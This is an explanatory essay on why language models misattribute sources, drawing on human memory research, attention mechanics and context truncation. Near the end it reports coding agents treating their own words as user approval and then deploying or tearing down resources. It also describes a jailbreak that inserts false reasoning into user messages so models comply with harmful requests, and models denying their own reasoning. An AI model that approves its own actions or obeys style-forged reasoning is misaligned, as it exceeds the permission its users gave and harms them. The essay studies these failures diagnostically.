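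The researchers didn't ask models to recall the second word at the test, so a *d*′ near 0 has at least two explanations. A model may have failed to find the pair, or found it and misjudged where the second word came from. Psychologists usually separate people's memory for an item from their memory for its source, as Arnold and colleagues did with the doctor's and lawyer's statements. A similar check would have shown how many of the models' errors were errors of source attribution.

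The instructions may also have caused errors. They defined the two answers by named slots in a data format, so a model could find the right message but misapply the definitions. The Gemma model's reversed answers suggest that this can happen. Llama 3.3's success shows that a model with no memory beyond its weights and its input can do the task.

### Whether the early turns were still in the context window

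This account assumes that the word pairs were still in the models' context when the test began. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and left the context length at its default. They don't report which version of Ollama they used, how much memory their graphics processors (GPUs) had or how many tokens the conversations contained.

Ollama's default context length rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens in version 0.6.7, according to tidely in *ollama*, a code change to another program that uses Ollama. Since version 0.15.5, whose release notes appear in *chore(deps): update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.15.5*, the default has depended on GPU memory. Ollama's *Context length* page gives about 4,000 tokens for less than 24 gigabytes, 32,000 for 24 to 48 gigabytes and 256,000 for more. Ollama's FAQ still gives 4,096 tokens as the default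 for everyone.

When the messages exceed the limit, Ollama drops the oldest ones until the rest fit, but always keeps the system messages and the latest message, according to the source code of version 0.5.13. faun.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson from a course on Ollama, describes the same behavior and adds that no warning appears unless the user has turned on detailed logging. A model could therefore still have the test instructions, which refer to an earlier word-pair task, but not the pair in question. It could then only guess, and its *d*′ would be close to 0.

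The experiment's supplement includes message templates and shortened versions of the instructions, which allow a rough estimate of conversation length. Conversations without feedback probably contained about 1,500 to 3,500 tokens. They would fit within a 4,096-token limit, but the longer ones might not fit within 2,048. Feedback adds perhaps a hundred tokens to each message, so the longer conversations with feedback probably exceeded 5,000 tokens and would have lost some of their early word pairs under a limit of 4,096.

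The difference between the two Llama models is evidence that context length doesn't explain all the results. Llama 3.3 could distinguish the sources without feedback, but Llama 4 could not. If the default context length was fixed, both models had the same one. If it depended on GPU memory, both probably had the largest, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters takes up 42 gigabytes in an example in Ollama's documentation, and Llama 4 has more parameters in total and needs more memory. The Gemma models are small enough to run on GPUs with less memory, so they might have had a shorter context than either Llama model.

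If messages were lost, accuracy should also fall as the test goes on, because each new turn would push out another old message. Accuracy did not fall consistently. Without feedback, one Gemma model became less accurate during the test at both conversation lengths, but another Gemma model and Llama 4 became more accurate. With feedback, Llama 4 improved throughout the shorter conversations and declined sharply in the longer ones. Losing early messages would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

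Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain the main result without feedback, but it may have contributed to the results of long conversations with feedback. The published details don't settle this. The researchers have archived the complete conversations, and an exact token count would rule truncation out if even the longest conversation fell below the smallest default. Otherwise, one would also need to know the Ollama version and how much memory the GPUs had.

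### Knowledge held in the weights

When a model answers from what it learned in training, it has no earlier turn to consult. Each batch of training text slightly changes the weights, and these changes accumulate in the same numbers. If two articles say that lobsters have ten legs, they change the weights in much the same way, and the resulting weights don't keep their contributions separate.

A title or a role tag in the training text can affect how the model processes that text. But the model will learn to link a fact to its source only if the link helps it predict something. Often it doesn't, because once the model can predict a word in the fact, knowing which article the fact came from won't reduce its loss on that word. Tags in fine-tuning conversations can also give the wrong source, because they mark answers written by people and other models as the assistant's.

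Models can name the sources of some things they learned. Llama 3.1 70B did not claim to have written the Declaration of Independence, presumably because many texts identify its source. This is a learned fact about a famous document, not a record of where the model read it. Similarly, most people know that apples are edible but don't remember where they learned it.

### Telling recall from reading

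The problem becomes practical when an application gives a model a document to answer from. Suppose the document states that lobsters have ten legs, and the model gives the same number. The answer would be identical whether it came from the document or from training. If the document stated eight, the answer would show which source had prevailed, but most documents agree with what the model learned in training. Both sources can also contribute to an answer, and then there is no simple way to say which one the model used.

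Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the activations. They ran a model on the same request with and without a passage of text and recorded the activations at the last token. For layer ℓ, let *h*ℓ(with) and *h*ℓ(without) be those activations, and let *v*ℓ be the direction along which the difference between them varied most across a set of 100 passages. They then computed

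shift at layer ℓ = [*h*ℓ(with) − *h*ℓ(without)] · *v*ℓ

This gives one number per layer for the 10 to 23 layers used in each model. A classifier used these numbers and some measures of how the passage changed the output to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. The reasoning is that a passage from the training data should change the model's computation differently from a new one.

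One study tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages each. Passages from before 20 March 2017 counted as familiar and those from after 1 February 2018 as new. A classifier that used the models' activations and outputs to tell familiar passages from new ones had an average AUROC of 0.84, with a range of 0.71 to 0.95. Measures based on the probability the model assigned to the passage reached only 0.55 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Removing the output-based measures changed the classifier's average by less than 0.01, so nearly all the useful information was in the activations.

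Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot yet tell whether a model read or recalled an answer. A model can read a passage it has seen before, and a new passage can prompt it to recall something similar from training. The experiments never forced a model to use one source or the other, so there were no cases with a known source to check the method against.

It's also doubtful that the classifier detected familiarity, because the two groups of passages differ in age and it may have picked up on that instead. The models came out in 2024, so their training data probably included many of the supposedly new passages. To check whether topic explained the result, Yu and colleagues chose new passages that were closer in topic to the familiar ones. The AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 in the three models they tested this way, but matching topics doesn't remove the difference in age.

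Results on other collections don't remove the doubt. The method did well on books, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, but the familiar and new books may also have differed in kind. On a third collection, also from Wikipedia, it scored 0.48 to 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where the two groups of text came from, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to separate. The failure fits at least as well with the idea that the method succeeds when the groups differ in some way other than whether the model has seen them.

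### Training a model to keep document names

If ordinary training doesn't preserve sources, developers can try to add them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and taught a model to cite it. They continued pretraining an existing model on invented biographical facts, such as where a fictitious person studied or worked. They generated 100,000 documents, each mixing facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document.

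The identifier consisted of the first three letters of each person's surname, joined in random order. A document about people called Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin was "bro-goo-aus-joh", which gave a partial clue to its content. If a model was asked where Lora Johnston works, it could guess that the identifier contained "joh", but the question didn't indicate the other three names.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the documents, with answers followed by identifiers. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and an identifier *s*, this training increases

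log *P*(*a* | *q*) + log *P*(*s* | *a*, *q*)

Khalifa and colleagues then asked the model about documents it had seen in pretraining but not in the question-and-answer stage. To cite one of these correctly, the model had to have linked the fact to the document's identifier during pretraining. They report that models could learn to do this reasonably well without losing much of their ability to predict text.

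Success depended on where the identifier appeared in the training text. The researchers compared putting it at the start of a document, at the end or after every sentence. When it came only at the end, the model learned to predict it from the whole document but did not learn to cite it after a single answer. In one variant, the model therefore recited the rest of the document after its answer, so that the identifier followed the full text as it had in training.

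Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, where a token can attend to earlier documents as well as its own. In early experiments, this made citation much worse because the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents, so the researchers blocked attention between documents. They also found it important to train on extra copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Each fact then appeared in several positions, so the model didn't have to depend on one particular sequence of words to produce the identifier.

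A learned identifier is much like the proposition that Anderson and Bower thought people might store with a studied word. It can be missing or attached to the wrong fact, and the model can partly guess it from the content. The model also predicts the identifier after it gives the answer, so even a correct identifier doesn't prove that the answer came from that document. In this experiment it almost certainly did, because each fact had only one source. But in ordinary training data, a fact such as the number of legs on a lobster appears in many documents, and the model may have learned it from all of them.

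## Whether source confusion in models is a failure of memory

Suppose a chat model tells a user, "You asked me to delete that file," when the model itself had suggested it a few messages earlier. A person who made this mistake would probably blame their memory. One might argue that a model can't:

1. A source error is a failure of memory only if whoever makes it has lost the source information or can't reach it.
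2. In a chat, the role tag that gives the source is still in the model's input.
3. So when a chat model confuses sources, its memory has not failed.

If a tag is still in the input, the model hasn't lost it, but might still be unable to retrieve it. The conclusion therefore follows only if a model can retrieve anything in its input, and experiments with long inputs show that it often can't.

### Words that people have stored but can't recall

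Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished available information, which is in memory, from accessible information, which a person can retrieve under the circumstances. They played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. The lists gave category names, such as "weapons", each followed by one, two or four words from that category, such as "bomb" and "cannon". The students had to remember these words but not the category names. At the test, half the students received a sheet with the category names, and the other half received numbered blank lines.

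Students with the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, although for one short list the difference could have been due to chance. The names helped most with a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they raised average recall by 19.8 words (126%), from about 16 to about 36.

Both groups had heard the same words and didn't know how the experimenters would test them, so they should have stored the same amount. Students who saw "weapons" might have guessed "bomb" rather than remembered it, but Tulving and Pearlstone could estimate how often this happened because they knew how often people name each word when given its category. On a list of 24 words in six categories, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing should have made about 0.16 of these extra words correct, but the students got 1.7 more words right.

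A student who couldn't recall "cannon" without help had a memory failure by any ordinary standard, even though the word was still stored. So the first premise has to cover stored information that someone can't reach. The second premise, however, only establishes that the tag is available, not that the model can reach it.

### When a question about source prevents the error

People can also make source errors when they could have retrieved the source information. In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then gave them a text about it. For some people, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes the two memory tests they used. In one, people answered yes or no when asked whether each object had been in the picture. In the other, they chose whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading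 text made people more likely to say that the extra objects had been in the picture if they took the yes-or-no test, but not if they had to choose a source.

Some people might have answered "yes" while knowing they had only read about an object, so in a second experiment Lindsay and Johnson asked whether people remembered seeing each object. They got the same result. Nuest repeated this experiment with a one-week delay, and the source question still prevented the error.

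The source question contained no information about where an object had appeared, so people must already have had that information. Those who took the yes-or-no test may have relied on an object's familiarity and never tried to recall its source. If so, the source question prompted people to retrieve stored information, as the category names did. Alternatively, those who took the yes-or-no test may have recalled something about the source but made an error of judgement by accepting weak evidence that they had seen the object.

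The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the second is, then by the first premise of the argument about models, these human mistakes would not be failures of memory, even though psychologists study them as errors of memory. So even if a model's source errors were always errors of judgement, that wouldn't make them different in kind from human ones.

### Attention as memory retrieval

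As a model writes, it works from the keys and values that it computed when it processed the earlier words of the conversation. It doesn't go back to the words themselves, even when they are all in its context window, whereas a person with a signed letter in hand can look at the signature instead of remembering it.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe attention as memory retrieval. They compare the keys to the index of a book and the values to the text on its pages. The weight on each value depends exponentially on how well the query matches its key. Making the weights proportional to the match instead gives a model from the 1970s and 1980s that psychologists used to explain how people remember.

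Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also stores keys and values separately, and that people forget mainly because other memories interfere with retrieval. They cite experiments by Richard Shiffrin, who gave people one list of words after another and asked them to recall the list before the latest one. Recall depended on the length of the list people were trying to recall, not on the length of the latest list. If new words pushed old ones out of memory, a longer latest list should have made recall worse.

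One could object that the cached keys and values don't need to be stored, since the software could delete them and recompute them from the text with the same results apart from rounding. A person who has forgotten something can't rebuild the memory this way, so perhaps the model is rereading after all.

However, a transformer can't reread a letter with a later question in mind, as a person can when asked who wrote it. If the model recomputes the letter's keys and values, it gets the same ones as before, because the letter's tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them. The question can only affect what later tokens retrieve from the letter. The model therefore has to answer from representations formed without access to the question, which is more like remembering than reading.

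Whether to call this memory is partly a matter of definition. The argument depends mainly on whether retrieval can fail while the text is still there.

### Retrieval failures in a complete text

A tag's share of attention shrinks as a text gets longer, as an earlier example showed, and it shrinks further when other keys are similar to the tag's. If the right key scores only 3 points higher than each of *n* similar keys, and everything else gets almost no weight, its value gets a share of *e*³/(*e*³ + *n*). That is 91% with 2 similar keys, 50% with 20 and 9% with 200. With 200, the right value is still available, but most of what the model retrieves comes from the wrong items.

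Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave many models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest entry in each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. Most wrong answers were earlier entries from the same category.

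Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun increased the competition without changing the text's length, so length alone was not the cause. Accuracy fell less in larger models, but not in models with longer context windows. Telling models to ignore the earlier entries hardly helped. In the made-up example above, the right value's share of attention would also fall in nearly a straight line over the middle of a logarithmic scale. That is some reason to think similar keys were competing in the real models, although accuracy is not the same as a share of attention.

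Later entries can also interfere with earlier ones. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared both kinds of interference in 39 models and found a consistent bias towards the first values.

A conversation links statements to speakers much as these lists link entries to categories. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models use such links, called bindings. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model might answer "Who loves pie?" by finding the second clause, by using the word "pie" to look up the name bound to it, or by following a direct pointer to "Ann". The researchers copied activations between prompts designed so that each method would lead to a different answer.

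In lists of 20 clauses, a small Gemma model relied mainly on position for the first and last few clauses. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers and often led the model to a nearby clause instead of the right one. Models partly compensated with the other two methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied people and objects, not role tags, but the corresponding error in a chat would be to credit a remark to whoever wrote a neighbouring message.

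An answer can be wrong even when retrieval succeeded. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight noun-action pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and then one of the nouns, and asked for the action paired with it. They also trained a probe to identify the right action from the model's activations at the end of the question.

Fourteen of the models made enough mistakes to analyse. When they answered wrongly, the probe still identified the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. The pairs were new each time, so information about the right action could only have reached the end of the question through attention. In these cases the model had retrieved at least some of the relevant information and then given a different answer.

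Ravulapalli and colleagues also shifted the activations of eight models away from the answer each model was giving and towards the one the probe identified. This raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and equally large shifts in random directions corrected fewer errors. For most of the wrong answers, however, the probe didn't find the right action. The models may have failed to retrieve it, or they may have represented it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

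Models sometimes fail to retrieve what is in their input, so the original argument can't rule out that a source error is a failure of memory. But we can't assume that it is, because a model can also retrieve the right information and still give the wrong answer.

### Content that arrives without its owner

Xu (2026) shows in *Mine or Yours?* that a model can retrieve what someone was told without retrieving who was told it. In Xu's example, two copies of the same model, Lambda and Theta, each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. Lambda's instruction was to choose the fastest delivery, and Theta's was to choose the most reliable. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge. Xu then let Theta's attention draw on Lambda's cached keys and values as well as its own, with the same position numbers for both sets.

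Theta now gave the right surcharge every time, so it could retrieve the content of Lambda's card. But when Xu asked which priority Theta had been assigned, it gave Lambda's priority in 49% of answers. Both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B made this error, and neither made it without the link.

Lambda's card named Lambda as its owner. Rewriting it to say "Participant Lambda was assigned..." reduced Qwen's errors only from 52% to 48% in a separate set of trials. A model that ignored the owners and chose between the two priorities on other grounds would be wrong about half the time. Theta made no such errors when Lambda's thoughts arrived as a signed text message.

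Xu then changed the position numbers so that Lambda's card came just before Theta's, and left the text unchanged. The errors fell to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even in Qwen, Theta had not learned whose priority was whose. When asked for Lambda's priority, it answered correctly 13% of the time, down from 17% before the change. The errors fell because the new position made Theta less likely to mention Lambda's priority at all.

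In Qwen, almost all the errors disappeared if Xu disconnected Lambda's cache before asking the questions. So Theta made the wrong attribution as it answered, which is also when people judge the source of a memory, according to the source monitoring framework. It had not stored a false belief about its own priority while it was connected.

No ordinary chat gives two messages the same positions, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often chat models confuse sources. The experiment does show that even when a name is in the input, the model still has to connect it with the right content, and the positions of the words can help or hinder this.

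### Five faults and how to test for them

A model can therefore get a source wrong for at least five reasons.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The input doesn't contain the correct source | Read the exact sequence of tokens the model received, correct it, and ask again |
| Not retrieved | The source is in the input, but attention doesn't bring it to where the model forms its answer | Give a reminder that doesn't reveal the answer, or remove similar passages, and see whether accuracy rises |
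| Bound to the wrong item | The model retrieves a source that belongs to a different passage | Include several sources, and see whether the wrong answers name the sources of nearby or similar passages |
| Outweighed | The model retrieves the source, but another cue has more influence on the attribution | Keep the tag and the meaning the same, change one other cue, and see whether the attribution changes |
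| Disregarded | The model identifies the source correctly but acts as if it didn't matter | Ask about the source separately, and see whether the model names it correctly but still acts wrongly |

By the definition in the original argument, a model has a memory failure if it doesn't retrieve the source or retrieves one that belongs to another passage. Retrieving the right source but giving it too little or no weight is not a memory failure. If the model never received the source, the answer depends on whether the system is the model alone or the whole product, which may have had the source and discarded it.

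A reminder used in the tests should help the model recall the source without telling it the answer, just as the word "weapons" helps people recall "cannon". For example, a researcher could ask the model to list the messages in order before saying who made a particular suggestion. Reminding it that "the assistant suggested this" would supply the missing information, so a correct answer would prove nothing.

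Testing for a wrong binding requires at least three possible sources. If only the user and the assistant are speaking, every wrong answer is the other speaker, whatever caused the error. Xu's cards also listed the priority of a bystander called Robin. When Xu asked for Lambda's priority after moving Lambda's card, 74% of Qwen's answers gave Robin's instead. Robin's was also its usual answer when there was no link and it could only guess. This looks more like a failure to retrieve Lambda's priority than a firm link between Lambda and the wrong priority.

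To find out which cue outweighs a tag, researchers have to change one cue at a time. Laddha and colleagues did this for conflicting instructions, but they measured which instruction the model followed. To study attribution, researchers would also have to ask the model where each instruction came from.

Asking a model for the source could itself change the result, as it did for Lindsay and Johnson's participants. If the model answers correctly, it may have had the source information all along but not used it, or it may have looked for the source only because it was asked. A probe that reads the source from the model's activations before anyone asks would be better evidence. The model's unprompted comments are little help, because in Laddha and colleagues' tests of two conflicting instructions, models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions.

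The faults can also overlap. Attention retrieves a mixture of values, so a tag that receives 8% of the weight is only partly retrieved. Other cues can more easily outweigh a weakly retrieved tag. The tests can show what would fix an error, but more than one fix may work.

### When the software loses a message or mislabels it

If a conversation outgrows the context window and the software drops its oldest messages, the model can no longer retrieve who wrote them. If a user then asks, "Whose idea was it to call the project Lobster?", the model can only guess from what remains. Researchers can check whether the source is missing by counting the tokens or reading the input directly. It remains unclear whether the source was missing in parts of the delayed word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues. For facts a model learned in training, the source may never have been stored.

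The software might also replace old messages with a summary. If the summary includes the project's name, Lobster, but not who chose it, the model will be in much the same position as a person who remembers a fact but not where it came from. But the original messages may still exist on the company's computers. Putting them back into the input would restore the source, whereas a person who has lost the source can only learn it again.

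If the software puts the assistant's words under the user's tag, a model that read the tags perfectly would attribute those words to the user. It would be wrong, but neither its memory nor its reading would be at fault. Relying on content would help here, because the model might notice that the message sounds like its own.

An engineer can check whether the software mislabeled a message by comparing the tags in the input with a record of who produced each message. If a tag doesn't match the record, the engineer can correct it and run the model again. If the model still attributes the message to the wrong source, the software can't be the only cause.

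### When style overrides a correct tag

Sometimes the tag is correct and the model still goes by how the text sounds. Ye and colleagues tested this by inserting false reasoning into users' messages. In one example, the reasoning was that a harmful request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. With this kind of reasoning added, models from late 2025 carried out about 60% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from almost none. Newer closed models mostly resist it.

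The researchers then rewrote the false reasoning to make the same argument without sounding like the model's own thinking. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Just replacing "The user" with "The request" cut it by 19%. Every version had a user's tag, so the difference came from the wording.

This is good evidence that the style outweighed the tag. A complete failure to retrieve the tag is less likely, because tags still had some influence in the role probe results, even when style had more. But a rewritten passage differs from the original in many ways, and a model can obey a text without attributing it to itself.

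If a model retrieves a role tag but gives more weight to style, its memory has not failed. The model is like a reader who sees the signature on a letter but concludes from the style that someone else wrote it. The reader may be right, since signatures can be forged. In a chat, though, style is normally easier to fake than a role tag, so the model is relying on the less reliable cue.

### When a model denies its own reasoning

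Many reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, but if a user asks about it, they answer that there wasn't any. Ye and colleagues compare the boundary between reasoning and reply to a "one-way mirror", because the reasoning remains in the context and influences the reply. DeepSeek V4 and some Claude models are exceptions, and can recognise their reasoning and quote all of it.

If a service deletes a model's reasoning after each reply, the model can't see it when the user later asks about it, so it is understandable that the model denies the reasoning existed. If the reasoning is still there, researchers can change a detail in it, such as the number of legs on a lobster, and see whether the reply changes too. If it does, the model must be retrieving the reasoning in some form, even if it denies that the reasoning exists.

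People can also be influenced by stored information that they can't report. Gershman and colleagues point out that people who can't answer a question can often predict whether they would recognise the answer. They suggest that people can tell that a query matches a stored key without being able to retrieve the value. So failing to report something doesn't prove that it is gone. The parallel with models isn't close, though, because a model's written reasoning has values as well as keys, and some models can quote it.

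Ye and colleagues think training is probably the cause. Developers reward the model for good answers, not for repeating its reasoning in the reply, so it may never learn to repeat it. On this explanation, the model fails to retrieve the reasoning when it needs to repeat it, but retrieves it for other purposes. Alternatively, the model may have learned to say that it has no reasoning, in which case it may retrieve the reasoning but disregard it when it answers.

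Researchers could give the model the first few words of a sentence from its reasoning and ask it to complete the sentence. They could also ask it to copy the earlier reasoning into its next block of reasoning instead of into the reply. If it can do either, it has access to the words, and its denial depends on how or where someone asks. If it can do neither, but the reasoning still affects its answers, it is more likely that the model is failing to retrieve the words to report them.

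### When Claude credits its own instruction to the user

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic's coding agent seemed to mistake its own words for the user's. In one, Dwyer asked Claude to preview an article and list the five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

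In the other case, Claude did not finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether it should try the missing routes again. It then answered its own question in the user's voice, saying the results were enough and the user would check the other routes by hand.

Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026) adds cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is a powerful, expensive processor) and later said that the user had given this instruction. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. As Ye and colleagues note, such errors are especially dangerous in agents. People give agents permission through user messages, so an agent that mistakes its own words for a user's can approve its own plans.

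At first, Dwyer blamed the harness, the software that connects the model to the user and its tools. The harness might have been labeling Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so sure the user had written them. If so, the input didn't contain the correct source, and Claude correctly read a tag that was wrong.

After many people had read the April article, Dwyer added an update with reasons for doubt. Readers had seen similar errors with other models and other software, including ChatGPT's website, so a fault in one harness couldn't explain all of them. The errors also seemed more common when a conversation neared the limit of the context window.

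Ye and colleagues count Claude's errors as role confusion. On their view, the instruction to deploy could have had the assistant's tag, but Claude treated it as the user's because it sounded like something a user would write. This explanation suits "Please deploy" better than "Shall I commit this progress?", which sounds like an assistant asking for permission. In the second case, Claude may have known that nobody had answered and carried on anyway, which would mean it disregarded the source.

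Claude might also have ended its own message and written the tag that opens a user's message. Software should stop the model at the end of its turn, but if it failed to, the words that followed would be under a real user tag that Claude had written. Both the model and the software would then have contributed to the error.

The link with long conversations doesn't show whether source confusion is a failure of memory either. A full context window contains more messages that could interfere with retrieval, and the software may already have dropped the oldest ones. But Claude had only just written the instruction to deploy, so the software probably hadn't dropped it. Longer conversations also contain more messages that a model could misattribute, so they should produce more errors even if the risk per message stayed the same.

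The transcripts can't show which explanation is right because they record what appeared on the screen, not the tags the model received. Claude's insistence that "that was your message" doesn't help either, since a false tag would lead Claude to say this, and so would a correct tag that it failed to retrieve or gave too little weight.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. After Bensen and a model had written a document together, Bensen asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into one section. The model replied that "you've been sneaking" it in. Bensen takes this as a sign that the model had lost track of its own contribution, although the conversation was still in its context. But the pronoun may just have been a slip in wording. The example comes from Bensen's own conversations, and nobody asked the model who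 had written what.

For Dwyer's cases, the most useful evidence would be the exact tokens Claude received. If "Please deploy" had a user's tag, researchers would next need to find out whether the harness or Claude had put it there. If it had the assistant's tag, they could replace the sentence with a plainer one, such as "I will leave the typos and publish the article", and see whether Claude still attributed it to the user. They could also remove unrelated earlier messages to test for interference, or ask Claude who wrote each of the last ten messages to see whether it confused neighbouring ones.

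Even then, a few transcripts couldn't show how common the problem is. Dwyer suspects that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something harmful. An agent may credit harmless remarks to the wrong person many times before anyone notices.
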